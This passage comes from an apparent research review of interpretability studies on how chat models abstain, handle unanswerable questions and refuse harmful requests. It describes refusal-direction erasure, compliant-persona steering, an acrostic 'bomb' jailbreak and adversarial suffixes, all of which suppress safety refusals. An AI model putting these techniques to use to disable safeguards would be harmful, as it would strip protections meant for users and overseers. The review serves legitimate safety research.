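The natural value added 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval of −1.2 to 4.2 includes zero. Only the extreme value had a clear effect, and that effect was much smaller than the 46 points from the published steering, which also edits the later tokens of the prompt. Much of the published effect therefore seems to depend on editing those later tokens, where the feature would not normally be responding to a name.

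#### Exchanging natural values

Che and Li also exchanged values between questions. They paired 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. Gemma abstained on 45 of the known questions and 86 of the unknown ones, a difference of 41. If the feature accounts for this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the known one (installation) should make the model abstain more. Copying in the other direction (removal) should make it abstain less. With $Y(c, z)$ as the number of abstentions on questions $c$ when the feature has the values $z$, and with 0 for known and 1 for unknown,

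$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}$$

A result of 1 would mean that the feature's value reproduces, or eliminates, the whole difference. Installing the unknown-entity feature added a net 5 abstentions, for a result of 5/41, or 0.12.

For some other representations, Che and Li added a rescue test. They changed the behaviour by editing an earlier layer, restored the representation to its natural value in a later layer, and measured how much of the change this reversed.

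| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

None of the four results for the published Gemma features differs clearly from zero, but the intervals are wide. For installing the unknown-entity feature, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34. This rules out a dominant role for the feature at this token, but the feature could still account for up to about a third of the difference.

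The grammar features show that the tests can detect a strong mechanism. These features help a small model choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and copying their values reproduced nearly all of the difference between singular and plural subjects. Even here, the result depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model. A method that matched the requested feature values more closely lowered installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's features, so matching the feature values more exactly does not guarantee a more natural internal state.

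The known–unknown directions are differences in means between known and unknown entities. In Llama, installing the direction's value nearly reproduced the abstention rate for unknown entities, but removing it changed little, as would happen if the model had redundant components. In Gemma, removal had more effect than installation, which suggests that the direction works only in combination with something else. Familiarity with a name may well influence abstention in both models, even if no single published feature accounts for most of that influence.

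Che and Li tested the known-entity feature in another way, with 500 entities that have both a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and raised the feature's value. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The vector at that token clearly contains the information the model needs to answer, but this feature does not contain that information.

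#### What single-token tests can miss

Ferrando and colleagues greatly reduced refusals by removing the unknown-entity direction, which seems to conflict with these results. But their weight edit removed the direction at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed one token at one layer. Che and Li showed the effect of this difference using another direction, fitted to prompts that instruct the model either to answer or to refuse. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, and removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Setting it to a natural refusal value at the same single token raised refusals by 29 points, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect if it changes the right representation.

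A removal test at one token may therefore underestimate the role of a feature that acts in several places. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on the published features, though it might have revealed a role that removal missed. Deleting a direction everywhere can overestimate its role, because the deletion also disrupts any other computation that uses the direction.

The successful steering is compatible with the weak natural effects. Steering shows that later layers respond to a large change in the unknown-entity direction, but that response can explain ordinary abstention only if the feature also differs enough between ordinary questions to produce it. In the matched pairs, the feature's average value differed by only 4.6 between known and unknown entities, about a twenty-fifth of the change that steering makes.

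The Haiku interventions needed strong edits, so they show that the "known" features can control whether Haiku answers, but not how much of its ordinary behaviour those features explain. Nobody has published the same exchange of natural values for Haiku, whose weights are not public. Unlike the Gemma steering experiments, the attribution graphs do trace influences at natural activations, but in the replacement model rather than in Haiku itself.

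### Detecting an invented entity without refusing

Other experiments support the distinction between recognising an unfamiliar entity and declining to answer because of it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two kinds of question using the model's activations. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

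Adding the difference in means between the two kinds of question made the model refuse less, not more. Galeone and colleagues also amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times, but refusals didn't change. This may be partly because the feature is in layer 22, after the fact-retrieving heads that Ferrando and colleagues examined in layers 18 and 20. A direction built from the output weights of cautious opening words worked better, cutting made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

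The cosine similarity between this direction and one that promotes refusal words such as "cannot" was only 0.12, and it was almost the same in the base model, before instruction tuning. However, further tests showed that cosine similarity does not predict whether a direction can steer a behaviour, so the evidence for the separation is the failed interventions, not the low cosine.

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a similar result in a larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. One of its features distinguishes known from unknown entities about as well as the Gemma features do, but steering with it did not improve the match between the model's refusals and its knowledge. Ablating 200 features together had a strong effect, but it raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero. Without a check of the answers,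 this effect could have been mistaken for control over abstention.

### Whether other models also abstain by default

Haiku's default may come from its particular fine-tuning. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model declined to answer 147, all about events after its training data ended. When it did not know an older fact, it gave a wrong answer. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, Kazei found several that mark an upcoming refusal but none that marks a made-up answer. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and abstains only when it gets a cue, such as a recent date.

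Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the recent questions it did not answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Haiku. This is weaker evidence than the Haiku graphs, because a high refusal rate could mean either that a default circuit stays on or that recent dates switch on a circuit that is normally off. Kazei attributes the difference between the models to post-training, noting that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. No experiment has yet varied that training while keeping the rest of the model the same.

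The Haiku graphs for the apology explain only the reply's first word, and Kazei's steering results also show the limits of explaining only that word. Steering Qwen strongly towards refusal made it begin almost every reply with a typical refusal opening, such as "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff"), but only about 30% of those replies ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without editing its activations, produced about the same refusal rate.

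Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question $x$, they compared the score of the likeliest first token that begins an answer with that of the likeliest one that begins an abstention:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model favours answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. On average, $\Delta$ was zero or higher for 27% of the questions with no valid answer.

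To find the components responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a penalty pushed all the gates open or all of them closed. Components whose gates did not follow the penalty made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those that promoted answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced wrongly attempted answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 42%.

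This looks like the reverse of Haiku, with answering as the starting point and abstention as a late correction. But the method would tend to miss the part of Haiku's circuit that makes abstention the default. Each gate's training signal depends on the difference between a component's average contribution on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones. If a component pushed equally hard towards abstention on every question, that difference would be zero, and only the penalty would affect its gate. In Haiku, the features that respond to any conversation provide roughly this kind of constant input. The results of Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe what distinguishes the two kinds of question in these models, but don't show whether the models also have a constant push towards abstention.

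## The internal direction that controls refusal of harmful requests

At first, refusing harmful requests seemed to have a simpler mechanism than declining to answer out of ignorance. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled whether the model refused. Erasing this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset.

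### Calculating and erasing the direction

The refusal direction is a difference in means. For a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones,

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

where $x(p)$ is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token near the end of prompt $p$.

Suppose that these vectors had only two dimensions, with an average of (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (2, −1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 5.4$ along this direction, and the harmless average only 0.4. Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives the harmful one. Erasing the direction from the harmful average gives

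$$(5, 3) - 5.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, -1.32)$$

and erasing it from the harmless average gives the same point. This happens in any number of dimensions, because the two averages differ only along $r$. Individual prompts can still differ. A harmful prompt at (4, 3), for instance, ends up at (1.12, −0.84). In a real model thousands of other dimensions survive the edit, and some of them may still indicate that the request is harmful.

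Adding $r$ at its original length moves the average activation for harmless prompts exactly to the average for harmful ones, so it is a more natural edit than the oversized steering in the Gemma experiments on unfamiliar names. But researchers usually add $r$ at every token, although they calculated it at only one.

Researchers usually erase the refusal direction at every layer and every token. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, report that erasing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. The direction evidently overlaps with something the model uses for purposes other than refusing.

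### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a convenient name and leave open what the direction represents. It could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the special tokens that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request lay closer to harmless requests that the model answered.

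The second grouping could also mean that the model had misclassified the request by that point, so Zhao and colleagues added a causal test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

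The first result is more informative, because a vector that only promoted refusing would not produce "Certainly". The second is ambiguous because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, and the refusal direction could make that word more likely even if it did not change the model's estimate of harm.

A model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak prevents it from refusing. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness groups in a Qwen2 model. It was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that detects unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation between harmfulness and refusal, and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

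*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) calculates its refusal direction from averages over prompts the model refused and prompts it did not refuse, instead of harmful and harmless prompts. This should make the direction represent refusal itself more closely, although most refused prompts are presumably also harmful.

### Whether refusal is a default or a response to harm

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes refusal as a three-stage process. Early and middle layers determine whether the request calls for a refusal. Middle layers then write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it to other tokens. If the signal is strong, later layers produce the words of a refusal. Whether refusal is a default depends on what the first stage does when a request contains no evidence of harm.

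In Claude 3.5 Haiku, safety refusals seem to be off until something in the request activates them, unlike the "can't answer" response, which is on until a familiar name suppresses it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused, although it writes advertisements for either substance alone.

In the attribution graph for this prompt, the words for the two chemicals activate features for the dangers of mixing them. Those features activate a general group of "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features and promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals. Features for the conversation format also contribute. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself.

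| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Complied, but eventually gave a warning |
| Harmful request | Wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Conversation format | Warned the user immediately instead of refusing |

The first edit shows that the refusal depended on evidence of a specific danger. The warning came later because the edit did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply. The third edit shows that evidence of danger was not enough without the conversation format. These edits pushed features to −2 or −3 times their original activation. Like the earlier edits to Haiku's "known" features, they therefore don't show how much each group of features contributes to an ordinary refusal.

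As a simplification, the activation $s$ of the refusal features behaves like

$$s = \max(0,\; d + h - \theta)$$

where $d$ is the input from the conversation format, $h$ is the evidence of harm and $\theta$ is a threshold larger than $d$. With no evidence of harm, $s$ is zero. The "can't answer" features have no such threshold in the corresponding formula, so the conversation format alone is enough to activate them.

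Haiku abstains when it fails to recognise a name, but it complies when it fails to recognise a harmful request, because nothing activates the refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues saw Haiku comply in this way when a jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku assembled the word letter by letter as it wrote, without first representing the request as one about bombs. Features for harmful requests contributed to a refusal only after the reply had mentioned making a bomb.

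The bleach circuit contains something like a default, but it concerns the form of the reply. Features for the assistant and for refusal suppress a group of features for warning the user, which is why Haiku gave a warning when the conversation features were turned off. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training favoured a standard apology so strongly that it displaced a more suitable warning.

Lee, Breck and Arditi found a similar dependence on specific harms in Gemma 2 2B. They wrote three harmless requests that they expected to be close to the border of refusal. The requests were about hugging a person, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting a client to pay for a service, and Gemma answered all three. They then calculated which features in layer 5 would most increase activation along the refusal direction in layer 15, and added those features one at a time to the prompts'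 activations.

Adding a feature for infectious disease made Gemma refuse the laboratory request because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding a feature for scams made it respond to a question about payment by refusing to help defraud people. The direct refusal vector also produced refusals, but with more general reasons. The choice of feature affected both whether Gemma refused and the reason it gave. The experiment used only three handwritten prompts and an arbitrarily chosen early layer, so it cannot establish how often refusals arise this way.

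The same calculation found features that would lower the refusal signal, including features for social gestures and farewells on the hugging prompt. Evidence that a request is harmless can apparently count against refusal, which is one property of a default circuit. But Lee, Breck and Arditi did not remove these features to see whether Gemma would then refuse.

Refusal rates also suggest that harmful requests trigger refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that pre-trained base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. If chat training had made refusal active in every conversation, the rate for harmless requests would probably have risen too.

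In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. However, recent pre-training data may contain ChatGPT's replies, including its refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates ChatGPT, also refused some requests as a base model, but directions transferred less well between its base and chat versions.

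Lindsey and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches Haiku about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to general "harmful request" features. They found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pre-training data. This finding is consistent with the results from base models, because a dictionary may omit a mechanism that its training texts rarely activate.

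Even if refusal is a triggered response, a model can have backup features for it. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose removal turned refusal into compliance. They found redundant features that stayed dormant until features earlier in the model were suppressed.

### Several directions with similar effects

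Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the difference in means is the only direction that controls refusal. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging over prompts, to search for directions that cause refusals when added and prevent them when erased, and they penalised any direction whose erasure changed the answers to harmless requests. Erasing the resulting directions did less damage to the model's other behaviour. Gemma 2 9B scored 56.7 on TruthfulQA, compared with 52.8 when the difference in means was erased.

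They then looked for whole regions of directions with these properties. For perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region has the form

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

and is called a cone. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone contains every direction between the two, such as (0.6, 0.8), but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each one by erasing 256 directions sampled from it.

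In the Qwen 2.5 models, the least effective samples became weaker as the cone gained dimensions, and this happened sooner in smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter version has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream and the 1.5-billion version has 1,536, so the larger model may have more room for distinct directions.

Several perpendicular directions may belong to the same mechanism. Erasing one doesn't change the component along another at that layer, but later layers can connect them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, activations in later layers aligned less with the difference in means, and erasing the difference in means likewise reduced alignment with the perpendicular direction. This may be why erasing a single direction can prevent refusal even though others have a similar effect.

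They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if erasing $\mu$ leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and $\lambda$ unchanged at every layer, and vice versa. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this criterion, though each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and with four erased it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no improvement.

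This is good evidence for more than one pathway, although the search selects directions for their effect, not their role in ordinary refusals. All the directions were also optimised towards the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated by editing the difference in means. In one test, they optimised suffixes for harmful prompts so that the activations aligned less with one independent direction. The suffixes reduced this alignment, and 36% of the attacks worked. Input text can therefore affect this direction, though ordinary prompts may not.

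Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice and requests that a model cannot carry out. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions related to safety were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

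Yet steering along the different directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% for both kinds of prompt. Differences would be hard to see at such high rates, but they report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left the two rates at 50% and 47%.

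The directions did affect how the models refused. Directions from safety prompts led to replies about harm or illegality, and directions from questions that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, along with more specialised features for each kind, which may explain the difference.

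A simple calculation shows that such a core could explain both results. Suppose that each refusal direction is the sum of a shared vector $c$ and a specific vector $t_i$, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then

$$\frac{(c+t_1)^\top(c+t_2)}{\|c+t_1\|\,\|c+t_2\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2 \cdot \sqrt 2} = 0.5$$

which is in the middle of the observed range. If only $c$ influenced whether the model refuses, all the directions would be equally effective for steering, and the $t_i$ could determine the wording.

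The erasure results fit this account less well. On a mixed set of prompts that the models had refused, erasing the main safety direction reversed 14.1% of refusals in Llama 3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma. Erasing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. This difference supports a shared component, but Joad and colleagues also report that erasing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with figures as low as 1.8%.

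Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts to identify several dozen features in Haiku that consistently influenced refusals and were strongly connected to one another. The features fell into several loose groups by meaning, which the researchers consider more consistent with a cone of directions than with a single direction.

### How a compliant persona can block refusal

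A model may recognise harm and write the refusal signal but still not refuse. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li reported that steering a model towards a compliant persona can stop later layers from acting on that signal. They calculated the persona direction as the difference in means between prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it not to be.

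The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20 and tested both models on 313 harmful prompts. They classified replies as refusals, compliance or degenerate text, such as incoherent output. They made all the edits listed below the second row of the table in addition to the persona steering.

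| Edit | Llama: refused | Llama: complied | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Persona direction erased at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
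| Persona direction erased at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction erased at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction erased at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Random direction erased at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Persona steering nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, but more than half of the replies were degenerate, so useful answers to harmful requests rose far less than refusals fell. Compliance figures can also depend heavily on the judge. When the refusal direction was added at layer 14, one automated judge labelled 98.1% of Llama's replies unsafe, while another counted only 0.8% as successful attacks.

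Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate in later layers, after the model has computed the refusal signal. The recovery to 96.8% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Erasing the persona direction at layer 20 removes the vector they had just added there, so refusals should return to about their original rate. Erasing it at layer 18 could not have undone an edit made at layer 20.

In Llama, erasing the persona direction at layer 22 or 24 restored most refusals when the added vector had been present for only two layers, and about half when it had been present for four. The vector therefore seems to suppress refusal through the combined effect of several later layers. Erasing a random direction did not restore refusals, so the recovery was specific to the persona direction.

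The experiment is also limited evidence about the order of the stages, because a vector added at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers compute from the same text. Any suppression had to happen after the vector was added. The experiment does show that a refusal signal in the middle layers is not always enough to produce a refusal. To test whether persona controls refusal in ordinary conversations, researchers would need to vary the strength of the persona direction within its natural range, or erase the direction without first adding more of it.

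## Whether not knowing, having no valid answer and refusing share a mechanism

A chat model can detect that something is wrong with a request and still answer it. In the persona experiments, earlier layers produced a refusal signal that later layers did not use. Questions with no valid answer may produce a similar failure. For instance, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but language models sometimes reply that it is 0.

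Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, consider two explanations. The model may not recognise the problem before it starts to reply. Or it may recognise the problem, but the information doesn't reach the components that determine whether it answers. They call this second possibility a routing failure.

Models may use one mechanism for all kinds of abstention or several separate ones. If they use one, training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make it admit ignorance more often, and an edit that removes safety refusals might make it invent facts. If the mechanisms are separate, developers have to train and test each one.

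### How models respond to unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. A reply counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing detail.

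Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two models with this training abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. The reasoning models often made up the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning. The automated judge was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

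Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones can fail in similar ways. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a problem about a beam resting on a bed that can push up on the beam but can't hold it down. In the flawed version, a gauge reading contradicts the calculation that one end of the beam lifts off. GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the calculation, but still marked the problem as solved. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the faulty reading.

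Fable detected the flaw but did not reject the problem, while Haiku's reply shows no sign that it detected the flaw. Whether Fable's reply counts as abstention depends on the definition. AbstentionBench counts replies that point out an unanswerable part of the question, so it might have counted Fable's.

Models can also abstain without recognising that anything is wrong. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on matching problems, some of which had no solution. GPT-5.2 could solve the smaller problems. On problems too large for it to solve, how often it answered that there was no solution depended on how hard the problem seemed.

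*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) more directly separates general caution from recognizing that no option is correct. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct option present, the models abstained on between 0% and 63% of questions, depending on the model. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

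In *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), the search tool reported that information was missing, so the model didn't have to work this out itself. The researchers removed the passages that answered each question from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. When the tool reported that it had found no reliable results, average abstention across two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

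Sonnet and Opus answered from memory instead and were right on 39% of the questions, so answering was not always a mistake. Instructing them in the system prompt to reply "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence raised abstention to 17.3%, a larger effect than the tool's message had. Having the information was therefore not enough to determine whether these models abstained.

### A direction that detects impossible questions

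Du and Hu tested whether models detect impossible questions internally. They gave 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, mathematics and code questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero or calling a text function on a number. Each domain also had matched questions with valid answers.

Their impossibility direction is the difference between the mean activations for impossible and answerable questions. Before computing it, they found the 100 directions along which the activations for answerable questions varied most and removed those directions from all activations.

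They scored new questions by their cosine similarity with this direction, using activations from before the reply began. The mean AUC was 0.939. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, since the same method separated hard questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61.

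*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) supports the idea that models hold information about answerability that doesn't show up in their outputs. In models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, activations helped identify questions with false premises even where classifiers based on the output performed at or near chance. This signal was distinct from the model's confidence that its answer was correct.

Du and Hu then calculated a safety-refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, following Arditi and colleagues. Its mean cosine similarity with the impossibility direction was 0.087, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Results were similar in base models. Across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning changed the cosine by only 0.037 on average.

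The low cosine could just reflect the difference in topic between a mathematical error and a harmful request. To compare behaviours instead of topics, Du and Hu took only impossible questions and contrasted those where the model pointed out the problem with those where it answered anyway. The resulting direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Recognising that a question is impossible therefore seems to be partly connected to how the model responds, but through a different mechanism from safety refusal.

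The models almost never used standard refusal language for impossible questions. When they objected, they explained why the question was invalid, so even this comparison doesn't involve two kinds of refusal.

### Steering with the impossibility direction

To test whether the impossibility direction affects behaviour, Du and Hu added it while models processed answerable questions, which should make the models treat the questions as invalid. They also subtracted it on questions the models had correctly identified as impossible, which should make the models answer. The table shows the percentage of responses this changed minus the percentage changed by steering with a random direction, at the best strength tested.

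| Model | Mathematics, added | Mathematics, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | below 30 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | below 30 | below 30 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | below 30 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

The direction changed behaviour by 33 to 52 points in ten of these 16 tests. In most of the others, stronger steering often produced degenerate text before it had a comparable effect. Explicit refusals such as "I cannot" rose by at most 5 points in 47 of the 48 settings where Du and Hu could measure them. The direction therefore affects whether a model treats a question as invalid, without triggering its usual refusal.

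The exact figures depend on how Du and Hu classified the replies. Language models labelled them using written rules, and the first author reviewed only uncertain cases. A second check of provisional changes in Mistral's code results found that 10 of 37 had received too much credit, although the best result stayed at 35 points. The Qwen3-8B results had no second check. Across 24 effects, including eight from tests on factual questions, revising the classification rules lowered 17 and raised five.

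These tests show that the direction can influence the response, but they don't fully establish a routing failure. The most direct test would be to add the direction on impossible questions that a model had wrongly answered and check whether the model then objected. Du and Hu measured reductions in false answers only in a coarser automated test across 16 models, and they draw no conclusions about individual models from it. They also didn't steer along the safety-refusal direction on impossible questions, so they infer only from its angle that it plays little part.

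### Refusals that share a direction

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much greater overlap between two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one example, the prompts ask for the phone number of

- a fictional character, which the model can't know
- a named resident of the user's apartment building, which it should keep private
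- the Library of Congress, as a control for the first prompt
- the building's management office, as a control for the second

They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the two controls.

The direction for each kind of refusal is the difference in means between the refused prompts and their controls. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. In two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

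Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a part specific to that kind of refusal. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, and report that each refusal direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto it. This isn't separate evidence of overlap, because the figure follows from the cosine $c$ between the two directions:

$$\text{common part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific part} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

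For $c = 0.75$, these are 0.94 and 0.35. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of 0.71.

The overlap was also uneven. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, almost the same as on safety refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was about 95% accurate on them but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. Alternatively, the second classifier may have learned to detect invented names, which the safety prompts don't contain. Gemma and Haiku do have known-entity features that represent whether a name is familiar.

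### Whether the reason for refusing comes last

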